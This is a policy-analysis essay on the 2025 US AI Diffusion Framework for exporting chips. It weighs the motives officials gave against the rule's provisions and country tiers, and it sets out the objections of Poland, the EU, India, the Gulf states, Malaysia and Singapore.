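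At least one official behind the rule took such risks seriously. In an August 2025 interview, republished as 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*, Jake Sullivan divided AI's risks and opportunities into four categories: security, economic, social and existential. He was speaking about AI in general, seven months after leaving office. When he announced the rule, he talked about leadership, hostile countries and "malicious actors".

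### What the White House and officials said

The White House fact sheet repeated most of the dangers on BIS's list, but it began by calling for US technology to underlie AI use worldwide and said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". A country that builds its data centres with American chips trains its engineers on them and writes its software for them. Changing supplier later is expensive, which gives the United States some influence over what the country does with AI. This is the US-lead reason, and here it favours selling more chips.

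The White House also said that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". Together, the two statements describe a world in which many countries use American AI but only a few can produce it. The fact sheet does not mention accidents or delaying the spread of AI so that safety measures can catch up.

Sullivan emphasised the same points in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He said that the US had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025) reported that he had told journalists this capacity must not be "offshored like chips".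 The comparison is revealing because the United States lost most of its chip manufacturing when companies moved production to Asia, largely for commercial reasons, rather than through theft. Washington came to regret depending on factories there.

Commerce Department officials gave more weight to security in the same release. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, wanted to keep the technology from foreign adversaries without stifling "innovation or US technological leadership", which is close to the preamble's argument. Matthew Borman, who oversaw export administration, referred to weapons systems and other military activities.

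Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, discussed the rule the next day at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he said that the risk from AI and the need to control an adversary's use of it connected all the chip rules since 2022. He was worried about AI's use in command and control, targeting and autonomous warfare, and expected the next generation of models to help with cyberwarfare and biological development. He did not expect export controls to stop China. He called them "a hurdle, a bump in the path" and said the US would have to keep innovating faster.

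In the CSIS transcript, his best-known remark from the event is about semiconductor controls on chips and equipment "going to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). He said these controls had "all been about impeding the PRC's ability" to build threatening language models. The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) quoted him without the words "going to the PRC", which makes the remark easy to misread as a claim that the worldwide rule was only about China.

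Others nevertheless thought the rule was mostly about China. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Estevez at that event, had said on the day of the announcement, in the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework*, that AI would probably become the most powerful strategic technology in history. He understood the administration's message to be that it mattered a great deal that the United States "get there before China". On this reading, concern about the US lead follows directly from the belief that AI will be very powerful, so the two motives don't compete.

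In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule" but still thought the method was good. He said the rule's main purpose was to make buyers accept rules on cybersecurity, physical access and remote access, not to reduce the number of chips going to places like the Gulf. In the Middle East, he had worried less about smuggled chips than about Chinese customers using data centres there over the internet. His account fits the preamble's comment that the country cap would encourage companies to seek validated status, but it is a retrospective defence by the official whose agency wrote the rule.

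By September 2025, Chhabra had moved to the AI developer Anthropic, whose chief executive had praised the rule. In an interview that month, published as ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he was asked how the United States should deal with the rest of the world on AI. He said it should build the largest possible trusted ecosystem in which American technology was "prevalent and even dominant". He did not name the rule, but his wording is very close to the language about American rails.

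He also said of the 2022 controls that officials had been thinking a great deal about where language models were going, but that the easiest point for people to understand was that the chips went into computers used for nuclear modelling and weapons design. This was true, but such work did not need enough chips for the controls to affect it much. If officials chose their public reasons for 2022 partly because they were easy to explain, they may have done so again in 2025. Someone worried about uncontrollable AI and someone who wanted American dominance might both have talked about terrorists, so the rule's provisions are better evidence of its purpose than the stated reasons.

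### Matching the reasons to the provisions

One way to test a stated reason is to ask whether an official who cared only about that reason would have written the provision the same way.

| Provision | Reason that explains it best | Strongest rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for data centres | Diversion: they keep chips and weights from China and other tier 3 countries | Frontier risk: the same locks keep out terrorists |
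| Control on closed weights | Frontier risk: one theft could give a terrorist group permanent access | US lead: it protects American companies' most valuable secrets and restricts foreign rivals |
| Country caps | US lead: they keep countries behind without keeping them below a dangerous level | Diversion: they limit leaks and push companies into the validated scheme |
| Location shares | Diversion for the limits on tier 2; US lead for the rule that half must stay at home | Frontier risk: a government can most easily inspect or shut down data centres on its own soil |
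| Headquarters rule | Diversion: it stops companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries | US lead: it favours American cloud companies in tier 2 |
| Doubled caps for aligned governments | US lead: they exchange chips for support of US policy | Diversion: better export controls abroad mean fewer leaks |
| No duty on tier 1 developers to test for danger | US lead: it spares American developers a burden | Export law governs transfers, so testing belonged in other policies |

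The security standards are the clearest evidence that BIS was thinking mainly about rival states. Operators had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a tier 3 country, and to screen more closely anyone who had worked for a company there. They also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. BIS did not say who might seize them, but the host government is an obvious candidate. The standards also serve the frontier-risk reason, since a stolen model is dangerous whoever steals it, but the screening rules focus on people with ties to tier 3 countries.

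BIS's rules for storing weights distinguished less between potential thieves. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface that only allowed tasks such as running the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it in six months would require about 127 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection can carry far more than that, so most useful connections would have come under the stricter rule.

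The control on weights also covered foreign models, because BIS argued that a model made abroad with US technology was just as dangerous in the wrong hands. If the aim had been only to protect American secrets, there would have been no need to protect a French company's model from theft. But the control could also hold back American developers' competitors. An Emirati developer with a very large closed model could not have expected a licence to send the weights even to its own branch in another tier 2 country, while an American developer with a secure site there needed no licence.

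Some of the gaps in the control are hard to reconcile with either reason. BIS promised that nothing in the conditions for validated operators would prevent a developer from intentionally publishing its weights. Terrorist groups and China could then have downloaded a model that BIS would otherwise not have let a bank in Lisbon store, so the exemption protected neither safety nor the American lead. BIS said that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and this is probably the right explanation.

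Another gap concerns staff. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the licence requirement in such cases for permanent employees of tier 1 companies, whatever their nationality. A Chinese researcher at an American AI company could have worked with the weights without a licence under this control, while a vetted company in Poland could not expect to receive them. This suggests that theft was not the government's only concern. American AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad, and the waiver looks like a concession to keep those companies competitive.

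The country cap is the hardest provision to classify. BIS said the licensing policy would let tier 2 countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", a limit defined relative to the leaders. A cap based on danger alone would have aimed at a fixed level of capability, but this one left room to train a model above BIS's own threshold. BIS also had a more direct tool, since it banned validated operators from training such models outside tier 1 without permission. It could have attached the same ban to ordinary licences and allowed more chips. That would have addressed a complaint from someone at Nvidia, who told the National that the rule would restrict chips for health care and scientific research unrelated to frontier AI.

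The best defence of the cap is that BIS could count the chips it licensed but could not easily check what unvetted buyers did with them. Limiting the total was therefore crude but enforceable. This argument supports having a cap better than it supports setting the same cap for countries as different in size as India and Iceland.

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the day of the announcement, presents the rule as a compromise between two aims. Officials wanted to draw undecided countries towards American technology and to keep the most capable systems under the physical control of the US and its closest allies. The second aim explains well why the rule set shares for where companies could locate their computing power, such as the requirement that American companies with universal status keep half of theirs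 in the US. That aim could come from a wish for dominance or a wish to be able to switch off a dangerous system, and BIS did not say which was behind the requirement.

The Carnegie Endowment also reported that officials wanted to use American cloud companies as gatekeepers in countries where they feared that chips would be diverted to China or used remotely from there. If so, officials intended the advantage that the headquarters rule gave those companies. Washington would find it easier to enforce its rules on Microsoft than on a new operator in Riyadh. But the reasons are hard to separate, because Microsoft would gain the same customers whether officials were thinking about security or market share.

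The purpose of the doubled caps is less ambiguous. In the regulation, BIS asked for assurances about protecting chips, which are a reasonable precaution against diversion. But the White House also spoke of "shared values" in developing and using AI, and it wanted alignment on clean energy, which does nothing to stop smuggling or to make a model safer. The Carnegie Endowment described the rule as an attempt to use chips as leverage for "geopolitical and technological concessions", and that description fits the doubled caps.

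The rule also set human rights conditions that don't fit any of the three reasons. Validated operators, including American ones, had to have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, and could not let anyone use their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the repression of democracy. These conditions reflect a concern about what governments do to their own citizens, which applies even if the AI is ordinary and the government is friendly to the United States.

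### What tier 1 countries and companies had to show

Officials described the first criterion for tier 1, about diversion, in nearly the same way each time, but their descriptions of the second, about a country's "ecosystem", varied enough to make it less precise than it looks. In the part of the preamble about chips, BIS looked for an ecosystem in which firms would use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the US, its allies and its partners. In the part about weights, it looked for one in which firms would use AI for activities with "significant economic benefits". The White House described technology ecosystems aligned with the interests "of the United States", without mentioning allies.

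These are different tests. Poland could meet the economic test by having companies that used AI productively. The test of common interests is about foreign policy, and the White House's version would require a country to follow US foreign policy. BIS applied one list of countries to both chips and weights, so the differences had no practical effect, but they suggest that officials agreed more on which countries to list than on why.

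The diversion criterion is a stronger reason, because chips sent to a country with weak customs checks or no export controls of its own could more easily end up in China. But Spain and Poland, which the rule placed in different tiers, are both subject to the European Union's rules on exporting sensitive goods, so any difference in risk would have to come from how well each country enforced them. BIS may have had good evidence of such a difference, but it published none.

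Other descriptions of the list put more weight on countries' relationships with the United States. In a Lawfare discussion, Janet Egan called tier 1 the trusted partners of the United States, including much of NATO. The Carnegie Endowment divided the 18 into members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, close NATO allies, and countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The US government needed the last group's help. Estevez had spent much of his time persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so it would have been odd to then ration their chips. Their inclusion serves both goals, preventing diversion and preserving the American lead, equally well.

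Neither criterion covered whether a government tested AI models, regulated their developers or had plans for an AI accident. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes whose founding members included Singapore and Kenya. Two months later BIS put both countries in tier 2. Their safety work brought them no benefit under the rule, although they might still have obtained a higher cap by giving assurances about protecting chips.

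The rule also didn't require anyone in tier 1 to test a model for dangerous capabilities before training, using or publishing it. Neither the certificate that a company there signed to buy chips nor the conditions for validated operators included such a test, so an American company could train the most powerful model in the world without giving BIS any evidence that it was safe.

An official worried about frontier AI could reply that export controls are the wrong place for such a duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI already required developers of the largest models to report the results of any safety tests to the government, but did not require them to run any. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published the rule.

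## What governments objected to, January to May 2025

BIS invited comments on the rule until 15 May 2025, the day companies would have to start complying with most of it. In the four months before that deadline, several tier 2 governments asked Washington for better terms. Poland's government was among the most indignant, although its foreign minister later said the country had been offered five times as many chips as it needed. India and Malaysia, where the cap threatened much larger plans, were milder in public.

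Companies usually give the size of data centres in megawatts (MW), but BIS counted chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the standard cap of 50,000 H100s would need about 70 MW. The megawatt figures below come from CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which took much of its data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure for Poland comes from its foreign minister.

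| Plan | Power | H100s it could hold | Compared with the standard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's needs | 14 MW | 10,000 | One fifth |
| Singapore's 2024 pledge of new capacity | 300 MW | 210,000 | 4 times |
| The Emirati company G42's near-term sites | 406 MW | 290,000 | 6 times |
| The half of Malaysia's projected 2027 capacity that suits AI chips | 1,700 MW | 1.2 million | 24 times |
| The Indian company Reliance's campus at Jamnagar | 3,000 MW | 2.1 million | 43 times |

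These figures are upper limits, because data centres also hold ordinary servers and companies often announce more than they build. The same cap would still have ruined one country's plans while leaving another's unaffected for years.

### Poland and the European Union

Tier 1, the list of favoured destinations, included 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) listed the other 17 as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004. Tier 1 also left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia.

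The European commissioners for technology and trade objected on 13 January, the day the US announced the rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they argued that selling the EU advanced chips without limits was in America's own economic and security interest, and that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Vouching for the EU as a buyer answers the fear that chips would be diverted, but it doesn't address the argument that the most capable models are dangerous whoever trains them.

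Members of the European Parliament, who debated the rule on 11 February, added that it undermined the single market, in which goods and companies should move freely between member states. A German company could have filled a data centre in Leipzig without a licence, but would have needed one to put the same chips across the border in Wrocław. A Polish company could not have used the tier 1 exception in either city. The certificate that tier 1 buyers signed would also have stopped a German data centre from renting out enough computing power for a Latvian start-up to train one of the largest models. Founders would therefore have had a good reason not to register AI companies in half the EU.

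In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned of "artificial divisions" in the market and harm to their national AI industries. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the restrictions could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

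Goods cross borders inside the EU without customs checks, so if BIS thought that chips would leak out of Bulgaria, chips sold freely to Germany could leak out through Bulgaria too, with only the German buyer's signed promise to prevent it. This weakens an argument that an American official could make for judging members separately, which is that each member enforces the EU's common export rules itself. A government worried about leaks from one member would have reason either to restrict the whole EU or to work with Brussels on enforcement.

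*EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that in February the Commission was also trying to coordinate a single response from its member states, and had asked their governments to tell it about any talks they held with Washington. Governments had reason to hold such talks because BIS offered to double the cap for individual governments that gave it assurances, and promotion to tier 1 would be better still.

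Poland wanted to be moved to a higher tier. The week before the rule was announced, its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had told parliament that the country would become a European leader in building "AI factories". The government had also announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, partly to develop a Polish language model. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, conceded that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit. He told Polish Radio that the limit would not halt AI development that year or the next but was a long-term problem (Notes from Poland, 2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, put the number of advanced chips in the country at about 5,000, mainly in universities and research centres.

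Poland's objections to its rank were much stronger. In the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand "that it has a loyal ally". His ministry said that nobody had consulted it. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had landed in "the second basket of countries" (translated in Murphy and Hązła's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance*, 2025). The founder of one Polish AI company thought the decision might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

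Murphy and Hązła find the ranking hard to reconcile with American arms sales to Poland, which include 32 F-35 fighters. A country that can guard stealth aircraft can presumably guard graphics processors. Chips are harder to track, though, which weakens the comparison. An air force can count its fighters every day, while chips pass through distributors to private companies. But the arms sales do show that the US government had no general objection to trusting the Polish state with secrets.

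Polish diplomats pursued the matter for four months. On 15 January a deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, met the US ambassador, and the American side promised further technical and political talks, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). Gawkowski raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February. By March, as Erling reported for Reuters, Standerski saw "a big chance" of promotion to tier 1. He also said that the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's place in tier 2. The administration may have had a reason it would not share, for instance because it came from intelligence, but Poland could not address a problem without knowing what it was.

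The US reply on quantities is strong, because Poland could have increased its stock of chips tenfold under the standard cap alone, without counting small orders, government assurances or validated companies. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski largely accepted this in May. In PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said that Poland needed only a fifth of its quota. He said the government had been annoyed instead by the sorting of countries into "categories and groups".

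Standerski's worry about the long term is better founded. The standard cap would keep Poland's total computing power the same while developers elsewhere built bigger clusters, so Poland would fall further behind. CSIS presented the allowance as shrinking because it would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation due in 2025, but those chips would provide the same total computing power. Standerski also complained, in remarks that Murphy and Hązła translated, that nobody could plan public purchases several years ahead when a new administration might change the country tiers, as later happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gave predictability as one reason for publishing three years of allowances at once.

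### India

India's government said far less, although the country had far more at stake. On 16 January, official sources said only that the government was evaluating the rule's impact, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). Outlook Business relayed reports that the information technology ministry had begun discussions with other parts of the government.

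A fuller account of Indian opinion came from a discussion at a technology summit that Carnegie India and the Indian foreign ministry held in Delhi in April 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the predominant view in India was that the rule would limit American companies' ability to build AI infrastructure there and hamper the country's development of AI models. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed 50,000 chips soon. The executive had a commercial interest in Indian demand, but the projects under way made the forecast plausible.

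This objection is about development, and the Indian side could support it with the joint statement that President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi issued on 13 February 2025. In it, the two leaders launched a technology partnership called TRUST and promised to produce, by the end of the year, a plan for building large-scale AI infrastructure of American origin in India. The Trump administration was inviting US companies to build in India while a rule it had inherited restricted what they could put there.

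The Indian government's purchases would have fitted under the cap, but the private plans would not. In January 2025 suppliers had offered the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, about 18,700 processors, roughly 13,000 of them H100s. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, had announced a 3,000 MW campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, at a projected cost of $20 billion to $30 billion, and CSIS expected it to use Nvidia's newest chips. Outlook Business described a smaller project there, a 1,000 MW data centre that Reliance would build with Nvidia. Even that could hold about 700,000 H100s, 14 times the standard cap.

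Defenders of the rule could point out that nobody had to stay under the country cap. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, noted in its explainer *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) that a validated Indian company could have up to 320,000 H100s in 2027. It said this was about three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which it called the largest public AI cluster in the world.

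But 320,000 H100s need only about 450 MW, so Reliance could have filled less than a sixth of the larger campus by itself. It could have leased much of the rest to American cloud companies with universal validated status, whose chips did not count against India's cap. For this reason, CSIS thought India's close ties to those companies would soften the rule's effect. India could then have hosted a great deal of computing power, with American companies owning most of it and the US government setting the terms.

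Renting computing power from American companies may be good enough for Indian hospitals and banks that need to run AI models, but it is not enough if the government wants Indian companies to train leading models. CSIS noted that most tier 2 countries were never likely to compete at the frontier, but that telling a country it will probably lose is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

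### The Gulf states

Unlike Poland, which the rule newly restricted, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023. For them, the rule allowed small orders without a licence and replaced case-by-case decisions about larger ones with published numbers. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clarity, since it had already spent months negotiating over Microsoft's partnership with G42 and was well placed to get validated status for its companies.

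G42 and its data-centre partner, Khazna, planned 406 MW across 13 campuses. That is enough for about 290,000 H100s, fewer than the 320,000 the rule would have allowed one national validated operator by 2027. The rule would have constrained them later, because the two companies also planned a total of 5,000 MW across the Middle East. In Saudi Arabia, Google was considering 3,000 MW near the King Salman Energy Park. CSIS noted that builders had not yet broken ground on most of the Gulf's largest projects.

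In public, Saudi Arabia and the UAE talked about investment. In January 2025, the Saudi crown prince told President Trump that the kingdom wanted to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years. In March, the White House announced an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, after a visit to Washington by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42. Neither announcement criticised the rule. Press reports said that Sheikh Tahnoon was also seeking easier access to American chips. This is very likely, but the reports described private lobbying, not a public position.

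The American case for controls was stronger in the UAE and Saudi Arabia than in Europe, because both countries did business with American and Chinese technology companies. The Emirati company G42 had promised to cut off its Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested in it. Saudi Arabia was trying to attract Google, and Huawei had opened a cloud data centre region in Riyadh in 2023. Data centres in either country could have rented American chips to Chinese customers over the internet, as Estevez had feared.

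If the aim was, as Estevez later said, to make buyers accept security conditions, the design made most sense in the Gulf. Companies there wanted far more than 50,000 chips, had the money to meet the conditions, and had already shown they would drop a Chinese supplier to get American technology.

### Malaysia and Singapore

CSIS judged that the rule would hit Malaysia hardest. The country had about 100 MW of data-centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 MW by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest AI chips. Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, and Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion. CSIS thought this investment would probably take Oracle over the 7% limit for a single tier 2 country.

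The Malaysian government's public response was calm. On 16 January the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said that existing data centres would not be affected and that Malaysia would wait and see, according to Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (2025). A month later he told parliament that the country might face "challenges in developing AI data centres". The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025) reported both this warning and his plan to negotiate and to encourage American companies in Malaysia to lobby their own government. He objected on trade and investment grounds, and did not describe the rule as an insult or question Washington's right to make it.

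Malaysia was in a weak position to complain about being treated as a risk. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 MW there by 2027, nearly a fifth of the projected total. Smugglers were also alleged to be moving Nvidia chips through the country to China. In The Star's *Malaysia committed to export controls, denies AI chip smuggling claims to China* (2025), the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, responded that Malaysia did not want anyone to exploit its position as a logistics hub and that its Strategic Trade Act covered semiconductors. In March he said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025), citing his interview with the *Financial Times*, reported that he had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules on data centres.

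All this is a good reason to check who buys and uses chips in Malaysia, but a weaker reason for the cap, which was the same one BIS gave Portugal. A smuggler needs only a few hundred servers, and the cap left room for thousands. ByteDance's leases raise a separate problem, since a Chinese company can use a chip in Johor for years and inspectors will still find it where it should be.

Singapore's record was ambiguous because many companies order and pay for goods there but have them shipped to other countries. Nvidia attributed 22% of its sales to customers with operations in Singapore, but the foreign minister told parliament that only about 1% of the chips physically arrived there (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Such arrangements are normal for a business hub, but they can also help hide where chips are going. Fortune reported in March that Singapore had charged three men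 with misleading server suppliers about the final users of equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million.

Those charges are evidence that people used Singapore to deceive suppliers, but also that its police and prosecutors acted, which is what BIS said it wanted from a tier 1 government.

Ministers did set limits on what they would enforce. The foreign minister told parliament that Singapore's law gives effect to multilateral export control regimes, which he distinguished from the "unilateral" controls of a single country. The second minister for trade, Tan See Leng, added that Singapore did not condone businesses that used their ties to it to get round other nations' controls, as CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reported. Singapore was asserting its sovereignty. It would help, but American regulations were not Singaporean law. A US official could fairly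 answer that a country with this policy offers weaker protection against diversion than one that has copied the American controls. The cap mattered less to Singapore than to Malaysia, because a shortage of electricity already limited how many data centres Singapore could build.

### What best explains a country's tier

The obvious possible criteria for the list are a country's record on diversion, the quality of its security and export controls, its political alignment with the United States, and the size of its AI industry.

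The record of chip diversion and the presence of Chinese customers explain the tier placement of Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states. They may also help explain India's placement, since Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had been exporting servers with advanced AI chips to Russia. They are a poor explanation for the placement of European countries. CSIS wrote that officials had flagged countries in eastern Europe as diversion risks, but gave no example of a chip that had gone missing there.

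The general opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held of countries' export controls cannot explain why it put Taiwan in tier 1 and Poland in tier 2. The quality of those controls should be the best explanation, because it is close to the first published criterion. But BIS already had a list of countries whose controls it trusted, Country Group A:5 in the export regulations, and Poland is on it, along with Portugal, Switzerland and India. American companies can send many sensitive goods to these countries without applying for a licence each time. Taiwan is in a second group with tighter conditions, A:6, alongside Israel and Singapore. BIS had exempted both groups from the chip controls of October 2023 and removed that exemption in the new rule.

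Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so capping its imports would have made little sense. The exemptions for the other supply-chain countries and the Five Eyes members are almost as easy to explain. The remaining ten exempt countries are all in western and northern Europe.

Political alignment with the United States does not explain why those ten were treated differently from their neighbours. CSIS suggested that Switzerland might be in tier 2 because of its tradition of neutrality, but Ireland is also neutral and was in tier 1. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was in tier 2, while Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2023 and 2024, were in tier 1. Poland was also in tier 2, although it had spent years buying American weapons and cultivating American presidents.

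The size of a country's AI industry explains the choice of favoured destinations somewhat better. By CSIS's count, nine of the 18 had more than 1,000 MW of AI data centres planned, compared with four countries in all of tier 2. Ireland has long been a European base for American technology companies, which would have protested loudly at a cap there. But this explanation also has exceptions in tier 2. Malaysia and India had more capacity planned than most of tier 1. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, already had more than 10,000 H100-generation Nvidia processors, twice as many advanced chips as PISM counted in all of Poland. In Portugal, developers were planning a data-centre campus of about 1,200 MW at Sines, and the chips allowed under the standard cap would have filled about 6% of the space.

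Israel is the strangest case, because it does well on two of the four tests. It is one of Washington's closest military partners, and its large technology industry includes thousands of Nvidia engineers. In early 2025 Nvidia was planning a research data centre of about 30 MW there. The best explanation may be Israel's history of arms deals with China. In 2000 the United States pressed Israel into cancelling a sale of early-warning aircraft to China, and the two countries quarrelled over another Israeli arms sale to China a few years later. BIS did not say whether it considered this history.

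Officials probably used different reasons for different regions. They seem to have kept out countries in Asia and the Gulf where Chinese companies could easily get the chips, let in countries they needed for the supply chain or trusted with intelligence, and divided Europe roughly by where American companies already had large operations. This explanation fits a generous reading of the second published criterion, about an "ecosystem" that encourages useful AI. But it doesn't account well for Portugal, Switzerland or Israel, and Poland still wouldn't know what to change. CSIS recommended that Washington publish clear requirements for moving up and create an intermediate tier for countries with large investments at risk.

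None of the four explanations has much to do with the danger of frontier AI. A country's customs service, alliances and data centres are weak evidence of whether a developer there would notice that its new model could help someone make a pathogen. *Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China closely, inferred three aims from the rule's design: to concentrate frontier training in the US and among trusted partners, to lock other countries into American infrastructure before China could offer enough chips of its own, and to keep China behind. The list of countries fits those aims better than it fits a ranking by safety.

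### China's response, and who disputed the danger

China's Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed the restrictions, and according to Eunews, Beijing called them a "flagrant violation of international trade rules". The ministry also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, a complaint it had made about earlier controls. China had a direct interest in the matter, because the rule was meant to stop its companies from getting chips through third countries. ByteDance's plans in Malaysia show how much computing power was at stake. China also stood to gain if resentful governments in tier 2 turned to Chinese suppliers, although CSIS thought Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia in the short term.

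Tier 2 governments were arguing in their own interest, but they had some reason to ask whether national security could justify a limit on Portugal. Even China, which disputed how far the United States could go in the name of security, had not denied that advanced AI was dangerous. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the EU, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE. The declaration warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

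The complaints from tier 2 are consistent with those signatures. The Commission said that the EU was not a security risk, the Baltic ministers defended the single market, and Polish ministers defended Poland's standing as an ally. Washington could largely answer each objection by moving the countries concerned to tier 1, and BIS would not have to change its view of what a frontier model could do. Sikorski's annoyance about "categories and groups", for example, would presumably have faded if Poland had moved to tier 1, even if Portugal had stayed in tier 2.

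Zafrul came closest to attacking the reasoning behind the rule. The Edge Malaysia reported that in February he said a few countries or large companies no longer had a monopoly on AI, citing the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just released a cheap and capable open model. His argument was about whether the United States could keep its lead. For someone worried about frontier risk, the same development is a reason for controls, since a dangerous capability is harder to contain once more than a few companies have it.

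The Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who had run a state-funded AI research centre, was more direct than any of the ministers. He took the rule to mean that tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", and he objected to that. An official who believed the preamble's warnings could have accepted his reading as the rule's purpose, but would then have had to explain why the 18 favoured countries were free to develop it.

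## The dispute over whether frontier risk justified the tiers

Several commentators thought the rule was about American power, which would explain the difference. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS analysis, warned that Washington risked turning tier 2 countries into "reluctant vassals". He compared the tiers to an empire, which he said keeps its subjects loyal only if its rewards seem within everyone's reach. Fatih Oktay, in The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion*, described a world of AI "haves" and "have nots", sorted by their willingness to side with the United States against China. ORF America, a Washington think tank, thought the policy would damage America's reputation as a reliable technology partner for what it called the Majority World.

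Together, the critics' arguments make a serious case. A developer in Lisbon is no more likely than one in Madrid to train a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so the danger of such models cannot explain why BIS capped Portugal and not Spain. The caps pushed countries towards renting computing power from American companies and gave Washington something to offer in negotiations. Foreign governments would have resisted an open plan for American dominance, but they found it harder to object to a precaution against terrorists and smugglers. This may be why their ministers objected to the tiers their countries were placed in without disputing the danger.

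*The Compute Hierarchy*, published by the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, applies two ideas from international relations to the concentration of computing power in a few countries. One is Susan Strange's "structural power", the ability to set the conditions under which others have to act, without having to threaten them each time. The other is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "weaponised interdependence", in which a state that controls a hub everyone depends on can use it to watch others or cut them off. Nvidia's chips are such a hub. BIS could demand a licence for a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Brazil, and the Brazilian buyer had no comparable supplier.

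The claim that officials used safety to make all this acceptable is the weakest part of the critique, because they hardly hid their interest in dominance. The White House fact sheet opened with a call for American technology to underlie the world's AI. Supporters were just as open. Lennart Heim asked in the subtitle of his paper for the think tank RAND, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (reproduced in part in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*), whether export controls can create a "U.S.-led" AI ecosystem. Heim described computing power as leverage for shaping how AI spreads. The rhetoric of a race with China probably did more to win support in Washington than talk of safety. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* connects that rhetoric with the belief that the largest AI companies are too strategically important to fail.

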